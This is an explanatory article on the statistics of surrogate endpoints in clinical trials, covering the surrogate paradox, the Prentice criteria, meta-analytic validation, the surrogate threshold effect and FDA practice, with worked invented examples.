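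Finally, the treatment may have an effect unrelated to the disease process, as torcetrapib did when it raised blood pressure. Baker and Kramer (2003), in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, give another example, hormone therapy after menopause. Combined oestrogen and progestin lowers cholesterol, as statins do, but a randomised trial found that the hormones increased cardiac events, presumably because they made the blood more likely to clot.

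Buyse and colleagues add that a surrogate can mislead even when it lies on the only path from treatment to survival, because doctors react to it. A doctor who finds cancer remaining at surgery may prescribe more aggressive treatment afterwards. If that treatment makes up for starting on the weaker drug, the trial shows no difference in survival even though the stronger drug cleared more tumours.

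### More good surrogates and more deaths

In the invented trial below, a treatment improves a surrogate but increases deaths, even though the surrogate still predicts survival in both groups.

| | 1,000 untreated patients | 1,000 treated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Good surrogate | 400, of whom 20 die (5%) | 700, of whom 70 die (10%) |
| Poor surrogate | 600, of whom 90 die (15%) | 300, of whom 60 die (20%) |
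| Everyone | 110 die (11%) | 130 die (13%) |

In each group, patients with a good surrogate value are less likely to die than patients with a poor one. Treatment raises the number of patients with a good value from 400 to 700, but 20 more patients die with treatment than without it.

Suppose the treatment had changed only the surrogate, so that treated patients died at the same rate as untreated patients with the same surrogate level. Then 5% of 700 patients and 15% of 300 would have died, a total of 80, which is 30 fewer than without treatment. But the death rate among treated patients is five percentage points higher at each level of the surrogate, which adds 50 deaths, for a net increase of 20. A trial that measured only the surrogate would detect the improvement that should have prevented 30 deaths, but not the 50 added deaths.

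The treatment is most likely toxic in a way the surrogate does not measure. Whether it saves lives overall depends on how toxic it is. If it had added two percentage points to the risk of death instead of five, it would have saved ten lives overall, and the surrogate results would have been the same.

### A perfect correlation is not enough

The surrogate in this table is a fairly weak predictor, since most patients with a poor surrogate result survive. Baker and Kramer show that even a perfect correlation would not solve the problem. They imagine a trial in which plotting patients' outcomes against the surrogate puts every treated patient exactly on one straight line and every untreated patient exactly on another. The two lines can have different slopes.

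Suppose that a patient's eventual damage equals the surrogate value without treatment and twice the surrogate value with treatment. If treatment lowers the average surrogate value from 10 to 8, average damage rises from 10 to 16. The surrogate predicts every patient's outcome exactly within each group, but someone who compared only the groups' average surrogate values would wrongly conclude that treatment reduces damage.

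Slopes can differ because a surrogate often lumps together things that are not equally dangerous. Adenomas are growths in the bowel, some of which turn into cancer. When two randomised trials found that aspirin reduced adenomas, Baker and Kramer objected to the inference that it would reduce bowel cancer too. Even if every bowel cancer starts as an adenoma, a group's risk of cancer is a product of three quantities:

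$$\text{cancer risk} = \omega \times \pi \times \varphi,$$

where $\omega$ is the share of people with an adenoma, $\pi$ is the share of those adenomas that are dangerous, and $\varphi$ is the chance that a dangerous one becomes cancer. A trial that counts adenomas measures only $\omega$. Say that 300 of 1,000 untreated people have an adenoma and 60 of these are dangerous. A drug that prevented 100 harmless adenomas would cut the count by a third and prevent no cancers at all, because $\pi$ would rise from 20% to 30% as $\omega$ fell. For cancers to increase, the drug would also have to create dangerous adenomas or make them worse.

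Baker and Kramer saw a similar pattern in a trial of finasteride, a prostate drug. Fewer men taking it developed prostate cancer, but a larger share of the cancers were high-grade, the kind more likely to kill. The number of cancers was therefore not enough to tell whether finasteride would reduce deaths from prostate cancer.

Baker and Kramer describe two ways to avoid this problem. The first is to use a surrogate for which the two groups' lines coincide, so that a better surrogate always means a better outcome. Coinciding lines are the main requirement of the Prentice criteria, the best-known statistical test of a surrogate. The second is to predict both lines from earlier trials and correct for the difference. Researchers can seldom do this accurately, because each trial gives only a rough estimate of its lines and different treatments produce different lines.

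### Harm that runs through the surrogate

A treatment can produce the surrogate paradox without being toxic itself. According to *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017), Chen and colleagues pointed out in 2007 that a treatment can make health worse on average even when it improves the surrogate on average and a better surrogate improves health on average. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) recounts VanderWeele's 2013 proof that a positive association between surrogate and outcome also does not guarantee that the treatment affects both in the same direction.

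A hypothetical pill raises the blood level of a nutrient and has no other effect. Sixty per cent of patients absorb it well but already have enough of the nutrient, so each extra unit lowers their health by one point. The other 40% have a bowel disease and cannot absorb the pill. They need much more of the nutrient, and each extra unit would raise their health by five points.

| | 60% of patients | 40% of patients | Average |
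|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the pill on the nutrient level | +1 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Effect of one extra unit on health | −1 | +5 | +1.4 |
| Effect of the pill on health | −1 | 0 | −0.6 |

Multiplying the first two averages would suggest that the pill improves health by 0.84 points. The calculation fails because the pill raises the level only in people whom a higher level harms. If $A$ is the pill's effect on a patient's nutrient level and $B$ is the effect of one extra unit on that patient's health, then

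$$E[AB] = E[A]\,E[B] + \operatorname{Cov}(A,B) = 0.84 - 1.44 = -0.6.$$

The covariance is negative because $A$ is high in patients for whom $B$ is low. These differences between patients make the surrogate misleading. None of Fleming and DeMets's four diagrams shows this case, because here the pill affects health only through the nutrient level.

Better evidence about the surrogate might not expose the problem. Suppose researchers ran a randomised trial of an injection that raised everyone's nutrient level by one unit. Health would improve by 1.4 points on average, and the nutrient level would look like an excellent surrogate. It would correctly predict the injection's effect on health, but using it to predict the pill's effect would still give the wrong answer.

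In *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions*, Ju and Geng (2010) trace the paradox to unobserved factors that influence both the surrogate and the outcome, as the bowel disease does here. Researchers who knew about the disease could analyse the two kinds of patient separately and see that the pill harms one kind and does nothing for the other. But Ma and colleagues point out that people typically use surrogates when they do not understand a disease's mechanism, so they are unlikely to know which patients to separate.

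A treatment that improves outcomes on average can still harm some patients. Ma and colleagues construct a case in which treatment worsens nobody's surrogate, a better surrogate harms nobody, and the treatment improves outcomes by three percentage points on average. Yet the treatment gives 23.5% of patients a worse outcome and slightly more a better one. The surrogate also meets the main Prentice requirement. Their real example of the general problem is warfarin, which prevents strokes but also causes major bleeding that kills some patients. A randomised trial estimates the average effect, but it cannot by itself show what proportion of patients the treatment harmed, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without it.

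### Conditions that rule the paradox out

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions that together exclude the paradox for average effects. They go back to work by Wang and Taylor in 2002. With higher values counting as better, they are:

- Within each group, patients with better surrogate values do at least as well as patients with worse ones.
- Treatment improves the surrogate across the board, so that for any cut-off at least as large a share of treated as of untreated patients exceeds it.
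- At every surrogate value, treated patients do at least as well as untreated patients with the same value.

The reason they work takes one line. Write $\mu_1(s)$ and $\mu_0(s)$ for the average outcome of treated and untreated patients whose surrogate value is $s$, and $S_1$ and $S_0$ for the surrogate values in the two groups. Then

$$E[\mu_1(S_1)] \ge E[\mu_0(S_1)] \ge E[\mu_0(S_0)].$$

The left-hand term is the average outcome with treatment, and the right-hand term is the average outcome without it. The middle term is the average outcome for an imaginary group that has the treated patients' surrogate values but, at each value, the untreated patients' outcomes. The condition comparing patients with equal surrogates guarantees the left-hand inequality, and the other two conditions guarantee the right-hand one. In the invented trial of 2,000 patients, 130 treated patients and 110 untreated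 patients died, and the imaginary group would have had 80 deaths. Improving the surrogate should have cut deaths from 110 to 80, but treated patients died more often than untreated patients with the same surrogate value.

A failure of that kind does not prove that a treatment is toxic. In the pill example, suppose everyone starts with the same nutrient level, but patients with the bowel disease start with a health score of 7 and the others with 10. After treatment, patients whose level rose score 9 and the rest score 7, so a high level still seems to go with good health. But untreated patients, all still at the original level, average 8.8, while treated patients at that level average only 7. The pill had no effect on these treated patients. They score lower because they all have the bowel disease, while only some of the untreated patients do. Random assignment made the treated and untreated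 groups alike at the start, but once patients are sorted by a level measured after treatment, the groups being compared are no longer alike.

### Why researchers can rarely confirm the conditions

The conditions compare outcomes as well as surrogates, so researchers can check them only in a trial that measured both, where they already know whether the treatment helped. They need to know whether the conditions hold in the next trial, which measures only the surrogate. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, call it arguably irrelevant whether the conditions held in the study that validated the surrogate.

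To apply the result elsewhere, researchers have to assume that the relationship between surrogate and outcome stays the same. *Efficient Testing Using Surrogate Information* (2025) describes its own assumptions of this kind as strong and untestable, but treats some assumption as unavoidable when borrowing from an earlier study. The relationship can change even when the disease and the surrogate do not. In advanced colorectal cancer, progression-free survival was once close to an ideal surrogate for overall survival. Buyse and colleagues cite an analysis of ten trials in which treatment effects on the surrogate accounted for 98% of the variation in effects on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the figure was 46%. They attribute this kind of decline to better treatments becoming available after the cancer progresses, which can lengthen or shorten survival in ways the surrogate does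 not capture.

A failed check is also hard to interpret, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the invented trial, an added risk of two percentage points would still have violated the requirement about patients with equal surrogates, even though the treatment would have saved lives. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) gives conditions that are closer to necessary and that researchers can test on observed data. However, Hsiao and Parast note that these conditions apply only when the surrogate and the outcome are both binary.

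Some statisticians therefore estimate how likely the paradox is rather than try to rule it out. Hsiao and colleagues use one earlier trial to estimate how far the relationship between surrogate and outcome would have to shift before the treatment became harmful. If a small shift is enough, the surrogate is a poor basis for a decision. Hsiao and Parast extend the idea to several earlier trials. They fit curves relating surrogate to outcome in those trials and measure how much the curves vary. Then they generate hundreds of plausible new curves, apply them to the surrogate values from the new trial, and count how often the predicted treatment effect is harmful.

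This gives a probability of harm without requiring the new trial to match the old ones exactly, but the range of plausible curves still comes from treatments researchers have already tested. If those were all statins, the curves would probably vary little from trial to trial, and the method could assign a low probability of harm to hormone therapy, which also lowers cholesterol.

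## Which statistical criteria must a surrogate meet?

A surrogate that predicts patients' outcomes can still mislead, so statisticians have looked for stricter tests. The earliest tests use a single trial that measured both the surrogate and the clinical endpoint. Later methods compare treatment effects across many trials, so statisticians can estimate how much clinical benefit to expect from a given improvement in the surrogate.

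### Prentice's definition and the four criteria

Before 1989, researchers mostly called a measurement a surrogate if it correlated well with the outcome and made biological sense. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, Prentice (1989) proposed the stricter criterion that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the clinical endpoint.

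Write $Z$ for the treatment a patient receives, $S$ for the surrogate and $T$ for the clinical endpoint. $f(T)$ is the distribution of $T$, meaning how common each outcome is, and $f(T \mid Z)$ is its distribution within each treatment group. The definition is then

$$f(S \mid Z) = f(S) \iff f(T \mid Z) = f(T).$$

In words, the treatment leaves the surrogate unchanged exactly when it leaves the clinical endpoint unchanged.

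Under this definition, whether a measurement is a surrogate depends on the treatments being studied. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might stand in for coronary heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs. Smoking history might stand in for lung cancer in a trial of anti-smoking education, but not in a trial of a pill meant to prevent cancer.

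Researchers can't check the definition directly in one trial. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, point out that it would take a large number of trials, and that the two tests would still disagree in some of them by chance. Researchers therefore use four criteria that they can examine in a single trial:

| Criterion in words | In symbols |
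|---|---|
| The treatment affects the surrogate | $f(S \mid Z) \neq f(S)$ |
| The treatment affects the clinical endpoint | $f(T \mid Z) \neq f(T)$ |
| The surrogate predicts the clinical endpoint | $f(T \mid S) \neq f(T)$ |
| Capture: among patients with the same surrogate value, treatment makes no difference to the clinical endpoint | $f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S)$ |

Prentice proposed only the last two as criteria, and later authors added the others. A treatment that affects neither endpoint is consistent with the definition, but a trial of such a treatment reveals little about the surrogate. Requiring an effect on the clinical endpoint is awkward, however, because once a trial has shown that a treatment prolongs life, a surrogate is no longer needed to establish that.

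The capture criterion does most of the work. Suppose it holds and a treatment leaves the surrogate unchanged. Then

$$f(T \mid Z) = \int f(T \mid S, Z)\, f(S \mid Z)\, dS = \int f(T \mid S)\, f(S)\, dS = f(T).$$

The first step averages the outcome over all surrogate values. In the second step, $Z$ drops out of the first factor by the capture criterion, and out of the second because the treatment does not change the surrogate. The treatment therefore does not affect the clinical endpoint either, so any treatment that affects the clinical endpoint must also affect the surrogate.

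### Why the capture criterion is demanding

The capture criterion rules out every effect that bypasses the surrogate, including side effects such as torcetrapib's. It can also fail without such an effect if the surrogate is too crude. Suppose a cancer trial records only whether each tumour disappeared completely. If one drug shrinks more of the remaining tumours than the other, and patients with smaller tumours live longer, then patients with the same recorded result will have different death rates depending on which drug they took. Prentice notes that recording more grades of response might solve this.

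A good surrogate can be hard to define. Prentice's colleagues studied whether trials of breast cancer screening could count "advanced" cancers instead of waiting for deaths. Among women without an advanced cancer, the screened and unscreened must die of breast cancer at the same rate, so the definition of "advanced" must be broad enough to include nearly every cancer that might kill. Among women with an advanced cancer, the two death rates must also match, so the definition must be narrow enough that earlier detection no longer improves survival. Broadening the definition makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder.

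Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about whether many surrogates would qualify, and cited the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial. Its intervention group had important improvements in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol compared with the control group, but not the expected reduction in deaths from coronary heart disease. Prentice suggested that the benefit of such improvements may take many years to appear in full and may never make up for earlier damage. If so, two people with the same blood pressure today can face different risks because one had high blood pressure for decades.

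### Where the criteria and the definition differ

Meeting most of the criteria does not guarantee that a surrogate meets the definition. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, constructed an example in which the surrogate has three levels and the outcome is something patients want to avoid:

| Surrogate level | Risk of the outcome in either group | Untreated patients | Treated patients |
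|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 50 | 150 |
| Middle | 50% | 300 | 100 |
| High | 80% | 150 | 250 |
| Patients with the outcome | | 280 of 500 | 280 of 500 |

The treatment affects the surrogate, the surrogate predicts the outcome, and patients at the same surrogate level face the same risk in both groups. But the treatment has no overall effect on the outcome, because it moves 100 patients from the middle level to the low one, which prevents 30 bad outcomes, and another 100 from the middle to the high one, which causes 30. If a trial measured only the surrogate, researchers would find a real effect on it and wrongly conclude that the treatment affects the outcome. Prentice had anticipated this problem and ruled out exact cancellation with a separate assumption.

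Cancellation of this kind cannot happen with a yes-or-no surrogate, because the share of patients with a "yes" can only go up or down. Buyse and Molenberghs state that the criteria and the definition are equivalent in this case, which is too strong if read literally. In the invented trial of 2,000 patients, treatment improves the surrogate but increases deaths. The definition holds because treatment affects both endpoints. But the capture criterion fails, because treated patients die more often than untreated patients with the same surrogate value. The definition concerns only whether treatment has an effect, not whether the effect is good or bad, so a researcher who wants to exclude the surrogate paradox also needs the capture criterion.

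### A small trial can pass a poor surrogate

To check the capture criterion, researchers adjust for the surrogate and test whether the treatment still has an effect on the clinical endpoint. The surrogate passes if the test detects no remaining effect, but a trial that is too small can miss an effect that exists. *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases* (Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin, 1992) therefore describes data that pass this test as merely "not inconsistent" with a valid surrogate.

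Buyse and Molenberghs give an example from a trial of interferon-α in 190 patients with age-related macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys vision. The clinical endpoint was losing at least three lines on an eye chart within a year, and the proposed surrogate was losing at least two lines within six months. Interferon was harmful. The clinical endpoint occurred in 54% of patients on interferon and 38% on placebo, and the surrogate occurred in 54% and 37%. Patients who had lost two lines by six months had about 19 times the odds of losing three by one year. After adjustment for the surrogate, interferon no longer had a statistically significant effect on the clinical endpoint ($p = 0.34$), so the surrogate met all four criteria.

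However, the adjustment removed less than half of the estimated effect. The remainder was not significant because the trial was small. With ten times as many patients and the same percentages, the test statistic would have been ten times as large. The remaining effect would then have been clearly significant, and the surrogate would have failed. Used this way, the capture criterion is easier to pass in a small trial than in a large one.

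### The proportion explained

Freedman and colleagues proposed estimating how much of the treatment effect the surrogate accounts for, instead of only testing whether any effect remains. Let $\beta$ be the treatment's effect on the clinical endpoint and $\beta_S$ its effect after adjustment for the surrogate. The proportion explained is

$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}.$$

The proportion explained is 1 if adjusting for the surrogate removes the whole treatment effect, and 0 if it changes nothing. Freedman and colleagues suggested looking for a 95% confidence interval that lies entirely above a chosen value, such as 0.5 or 0.75.

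They tried the method on a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men. About 6.9% of the men on the drug died of coronary heart disease or had a heart attack, compared with 8.8% on placebo. Adjusting for cholesterol levels measured after one year halved the drug's estimated effect, from −0.261 to −0.131 on the log-odds scale, which gives a proportion explained of 0.50. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 5.91. Although the trial lasted more than seven years, it could show only that lower cholesterol explained some of the benefit, not whether it explained a little or all of it.

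The interval is so wide because the method divides by the treatment effect, which was uncertain. The estimated effect was only about twice its standard error, a measure of how much an estimate varies by chance. Freedman and colleagues calculated how often a trial could show that a surrogate explains at least half of the effect when it truly explains all of it. In conditions like those of the cholesterol trial, the chance is 39% when the effect is twice its standard error and 92% when it is four times. The chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least three-quarters is only 73% even when the effect is eight times its standard error. Buyse and Molenberghs object that researchers who already have such strong evidence on the clinical endpoint hardly need a surrogate.

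Even a perfect surrogate can appear to explain only part of an effect. Freedman and colleagues note that a person's cholesterol varies from one reading to the next, so adjusting for a single reading removes only part of cholesterol's influence. The share explained also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. In one of their examples, the surrogate explains 50% of the effect in log odds but 73% in excess odds.

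The more basic problem is that the proportion explained is not a proportion. In the invented trial of 2,000 patients, treatment raises the death rate by 2 percentage points overall and by 5 points among patients with the same surrogate value. The proportion explained is therefore

$$1 - \frac{5}{2} = -1.5,$$

or minus 150%. The formula divides the 3-point benefit expected from the better surrogate by the 2-point net harm, which has the opposite sign. Keeping the same improvement in the surrogate and changing only the toxicity gives very different results:

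| Deaths added by toxicity | Net effect on the death rate | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | −3 points | 1 |
| 2 points | −1 point | 3 |
| 3 points | 0 | Undefined |
| 5 points | +2 points | −1.5 |

A value above 1 here means that the drug is also doing harm by another path, not that the surrogate is especially good. Impossible proportions also occur in real data. Molenberghs (2022), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, lists 1.34 for a surrogate in ovarian cancer and −0.94 for one in schizophrenia, the latter with an infinitely wide confidence interval.

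### Separating the two levels

Buyse and Molenberghs argue that the proportion explained mixes two separate questions, and they replace it with a measure for each. The relative effect is the treatment's effect on the clinical endpoint, $\beta$, divided by its effect on the surrogate, $\alpha$:

$$RE = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}.$$

The adjusted association, $\rho_Z$, is the correlation between surrogate and clinical endpoint among patients given the same treatment. It measures the individual-level association. If both endpoints are continuous and on a standard scale, then

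$$PE = \frac{\rho_Z}{RE}.$$

A poor surrogate can get a perfect score under this formula. The proportion explained is 1 when the correlation and the relative effect are both 1, but also when both are 0.5.

In the interferon trial, the estimated relative effect was 0.94, meaning the drug harmed the surrogate and the clinical endpoint almost equally, but the confidence interval ran from 0.20 to 3.15. The individual-level association was much clearer, with an odds ratio of 18.5 and an interval from 8.9 to 38.8. This difference in precision is typical because every patient provides information about how the two endpoints are associated, whereas the whole trial provides only one estimate of the treatment effect on each endpoint.

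Even a precise relative effect would be little use for predicting the next trial, because researchers would have to assume that the effect on the clinical endpoint is always the same multiple of the effect on the surrogate. On a graph of the two effects, this amounts to drawing a line from the origin through a single point. Researchers need more trials to find out whether other treatments fall on that line.

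### Measuring surrogacy across many trials

Buyse and colleagues' paper of 2000 extends both measures to many trials with a two-stage model. In the first stage, researchers estimate the treatment's two effects within each trial. For patient $j$ in trial $i$,

$$S_{ij} = \mu_{Si} + \alpha_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Sij}, \qquad T_{ij} = \mu_{Ti} + \beta_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Tij}.$$

Here $\mu_{Si}$ and $\mu_{Ti}$ are the averages in the comparison group, $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are the treatment effects on the surrogate and the clinical endpoint, and the $\varepsilon$ terms are the remaining differences between patients. The individual-level $R^2$ is the squared correlation between $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$.

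In the second stage, each trial becomes one point on a graph, with $\alpha_i$ on the horizontal axis and $\beta_i$ on the vertical. In its simplest form, the model fits a straight line,

$$\beta_i = \lambda_0 + \lambda_1 \alpha_i + \text{error}.$$

The trial-level $R^2$ is the share of the variation in $\beta_i$ that the line accounts for. A value of 1 means the effect on the surrogate exactly determines the effect on the clinical endpoint, and a value of 0 means the line does not help predict it. The breast cancer figure of about 3% discussed earlier is a trial-level $R^2$.

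This method avoids some of the difficulties of the single-trial criteria. No trial needs a statistically significant effect, so trials of ineffective treatments also count as evidence. The line also need not pass through the origin. However, the trials must differ in how well their treatments worked, because trials that all had the same effect would give no line to fit. Buyse and colleagues regard other differences between trials, such as in patients and study design, as an advantage, because a relationship that stays the same despite them is more likely to hold in the next trial.

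### A validation in ovarian cancer

In the same paper, Buyse and colleagues tested time to progression as a surrogate for survival in advanced ovarian cancer. They had data on 1,194 patients from four trials of adding doxorubicin to the same two chemotherapy drugs. Four trials give too few points to fit a line reliably, so they divided the two larger trials by treatment centre. This gave them 50 units of 2 to 274 patients each.

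The individual-level $R^2$ was 0.89 and the trial-level $R^2$ was 0.94, with a standard error of 0.02. Buyse and colleagues concluded that time to progression could replace survival in this disease. A researcher applying the four single-trial criteria would have had to stop there, with the question still open, because doxorubicin's effect on survival in the two larger trials together was not quite significant ($p = 0.08$).

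The trial-level $R^2$ of 0.94 deserves some caution because many of the units were tiny. If the healthier patients in a small centre happen to be in the doxorubicin group, doxorubicin will seem to improve both time to progression and survival. Chance alone can therefore make the two estimated effects correlate across units. Burzykowski, in *Meta-analysis and validation of surrogate endpoints*, warns that this can bias the estimated correlation and calls validation by centre problematic. In the ovarian data, chance errors in the two effects would be about as closely correlated as the two endpoints are in individual patients, which could by itself produce an $R^2$ of about 0.89. Buyse and colleagues also fitted a model that separates chance from real differences between units. It gave an $R^2$ of 0.95, but with a standard error of 0.10 instead of 0.02.

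Individual predictions were also imprecise despite the high $R^2$. In one of the smaller trials, with 274 patients, doxorubicin lengthened the time to progression by about 28%. Buyse and colleagues used the line fitted to the two larger trials to predict that survival would be about 19% longer. It was 15% longer, which is close, but the uncertainty around the prediction ranged from slightly shorter survival to survival about 50% longer. Using the surrogate would not have saved much time either, since most patients died within a year of progression.

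One unusual trial can also strongly influence $R^2$. Burzykowski lists the effects on progression-free survival and overall survival in ten trials in advanced colorectal cancer. A simple line through the ten points gives a trial-level $R^2$ of 0.93, or 0.98 after correction for estimation error. But in one trial of 148 patients, treatment cut the rate of progression or death by about 75% and the death rate by about 70%, far more than in any of the others. Without that trial, the uncorrected $R^2$ falls to about 0.55. Researchers later found a much lower figure in 22 trials, and better treatments after progression may not be the only reason, because the original evidence may have been weaker than it looked.

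Some surrogates perform better, and in much larger datasets. In their 2022 review, Buyse and colleagues describe eight trials in 21,480 patients with early HER2-positive breast cancer, a type in which the tumour makes too much of a growth-promoting protein. The surrogate was disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. Its trial-level $R^2$ for overall survival was 0.85 (confidence interval 0.67 to 1.00), excluding one outlying trial. It takes about six years for 20% of these patients to relapse or die, but about 13 years for 20% to die, so using the surrogate could halve the length of a trial.

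### The surrogate threshold effect

A doctor or regulator looking at a new trial needs to know whether the improvement in the surrogate is large enough to expect a clinical benefit. $R^2$ does not show this directly. *Surrogate threshold effect* (Burzykowski and Buyse, 2006) proposes using as the threshold the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a statistically significant effect on the clinical endpoint.

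Cancer trials usually express treatment effects as hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 0.8 for death means that treated patients die at 80% of the rate of the comparison group. Statisticians work with its logarithm, and reversing the sign makes positive numbers mean benefit. Let $\alpha_0$ be the new treatment's effect on the surrogate on this scale. The line from earlier trials predicts a clinical effect of $\lambda_0 + \lambda_1 \alpha_0$, give or take some half-width $h$. The lower end of the prediction interval is

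$$l(\alpha_0) = \lambda_0 + \lambda_1 \alpha_0 - h.$$

The threshold is the value at which this lower end reaches zero. With a positive slope, it is

$$\alpha_0 = \frac{h - \lambda_0}{\lambda_1}.$$

Suppose the slope is 0.5, the intercept is zero and the half-width is 0.2. The threshold is then $0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4$, or a hazard ratio of $e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$, so a new drug would have to cut the rate of progression by about a third before researchers could confidently predict any survival benefit. If it cut the rate by only a fifth, the predicted hazard ratio for death would be 0.89, with an interval from 0.73 to 1.09, so the drug might have no effect on survival or might shorten it.

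A drug that just reaches the threshold may not have a large benefit. In this example, its predicted hazard ratio for death is 0.82, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.00.

The half-width depends on how much data researchers have and how closely the earlier trials follow the line. Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*, set out the calculation. If the new trial measures the surrogate effect exactly, a 95% interval has

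$$h = 1.96\sqrt{V + (1 - R^2)\operatorname{Var}(\beta)},$$

where $V$ is the uncertainty in the fitted line, $R^2$ is the trial-level value and $\operatorname{Var}(\beta)$ is the variance of the true clinical effects across trials. Even with a perfectly known line and an $R^2$ of 0.9, the half-width is about 0.19 if those clinical effects have a standard deviation of 0.3. A surrogate with an impressive $R^2$ can therefore still have a demanding threshold.

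The example above treats $V$ as fixed and ignores error in measuring the new trial's surrogate effect. In practice, $V$ grows as that effect moves away from those in earlier trials, so researchers find the threshold by solving a quadratic equation, which may have no solution. If the new trial measures the surrogate effect with a standard error of 0.1, the threshold in the example rises from 0.4 to about 0.45, a hazard ratio of 0.64.

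Molenberghs and colleagues recommend comparing the threshold with the effects that treatments have had on the surrogate. A threshold of a one-third reduction in progression is useful if earlier drugs typically cut progression by half, but the surrogate has little practical use if none has cut it by more than a fifth, even if its $R^2$ is high.

### Principal stratification

In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed principal stratification, which groups patients by the pair of surrogate values they would have with and without treatment. This pair is the same whichever treatment a patient receives, so comparisons within a group are fair. The capture criterion instead sorts patients by a surrogate value that the treatment may already have changed. Frangakis and Rubin's minimum condition for a surrogate is that treatment has no clinical effect on patients whose surrogate it would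 not change. In the invented pill example, the nutrient level fails the capture criterion but meets this condition, because the pill has no effect on patients who cannot absorb it. The pill harms patients on average, however, so meeting the condition does not rule out the surrogate paradox. In practice, as Molenberghs explains, analysts cannot tell from trial data how a patient's values with and without treatment are correlated, so they have to try different assumptions and see how much the answer changes.

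### Data requirements and undetected errors

| Criterion or measure | Data it needs | An error it can leave undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Four single-trial criteria | One trial with clear effects on both endpoints | An effect that bypasses the surrogate but is too small for the trial to detect |
| Proportion explained | One trial with a very strong effect on the clinical endpoint | A harm and a benefit that both bypass the surrogate and cancel out |
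| Relative effect | One trial with a clear effect on the surrogate and a precise estimate of the clinical effect | A different ratio for the next treatment |
| Individual-level association | Both endpoints for each patient, even from one trial | Toxicity that raises every treated patient's risk equally |
| Trial-level $R^2$ | Both endpoints from many trials whose treatment effects differ | A new treatment that does not follow the line |
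| Surrogate threshold effect | The same trials, plus the surrogate effect in the new trial | A new treatment that does not follow the line |
| Principal stratification | Usually one trial, plus assumptions that data cannot test | A wrong assumption |

Every method in the table needs trials in which enough patients reached the clinical endpoint. Burzykowski points out that even large trials may estimate the effect on a rare event poorly. Chance differences between trials can then exceed the real ones, which makes the trial-level correlation an unreliable measure of how the true effects are related.

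Even with more trials, researchers still have to extrapolate to new treatments. Buyse and colleagues (2000) call this a "leap of faith" that researchers have to justify mainly on biological grounds. According to Molenberghs and colleagues, researchers usually accept a surrogate for a new drug if the drug belongs to the same class as those already tested, but this judgement is rather subjective because clinical experts have to decide which drugs count as the same class.

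## How do regulators decide when to trust a surrogate?

Even with strong statistical evidence, regulators must judge whether a surrogate that predicted outcomes for earlier drugs will do so for a new one. In the United States, the FDA makes this judgement without a fixed cut-off for the trial-level association. It grades surrogates by the strength of the evidence and ties each one to a stated use. If the evidence for a surrogate is promising but incomplete, the FDA can approve a drug on condition that the company later tests whether patients benefit.

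### Three grades of surrogate

The FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guidance for drug companies, distinguishes three grades of surrogate. The FDA and NIH glossary calls those in the lowest grade candidates, meaning that researchers are still evaluating them.

| Grade | State of the evidence | What it can support | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Too weak to rely on | No approval | Available biomarkers in many serious diseases |
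| Reasonably likely to predict benefit | A plausible mechanism and some supporting data | Accelerated approval, followed by a confirmatory trial | Sputum free of bacteria in lung tuberculosis |
| Validated | Known to predict clinical benefit | Traditional approval | Blood pressure, for strokes |

The FDA assigns the middle grade by judging how well researchers understand the disease and the surrogate's part in it, and whether the surrogate consistently correlates with the outcome in patients. It warns that correlation alone is not enough, citing premature heartbeats and HDL cholesterol. The most persuasive evidence is a strong trial-level association. Evidence from drugs of the same class counts for more than evidence from unrelated drugs.

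In rare diseases that evidence often doesn't exist, so the FDA relies instead on animal studies, epidemiology and an understanding of the disease. It also considers the size of the effect. Eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, makes the body produce a shortened form of dystrophin, the muscle protein that these patients lack. According to *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), a white paper from the American drug-assessment body ICER, key FDA staff thought a dystrophin level of at least 10% of normal would be reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Patients in the trials reached less than 1%. The FDA approved the drug anyway in 2016, despite sharp internal disagreement.

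### Context of use

A surrogate's grade applies only to its context of use, which is the stated population, type of treatment and decision for which the FDA has judged the measurement fit. For example, a fall in temperature shows that a drug reduces fever, but not that it treats the infection.

How well haemoglobin works as a surrogate depends on the disease. In chronic kidney disease, the CHOIR trial found that aiming for higher haemoglobin harmed patients. In sickle cell disease, which destroys red blood cells, the FDA has treated a rise of more than 1 gram per decilitre after 24 weeks as reasonably likely to predict that patients will feel or function better. The agency gave voxelotor accelerated approval on this measure in 2019. Pfizer withdrew the drug in September 2024 because later data suggested more deaths and more painful crises among patients taking it. The FDA's draft guidance,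 published three months later, still lists the haemoglobin measure as an example of a reasonably likely surrogate.

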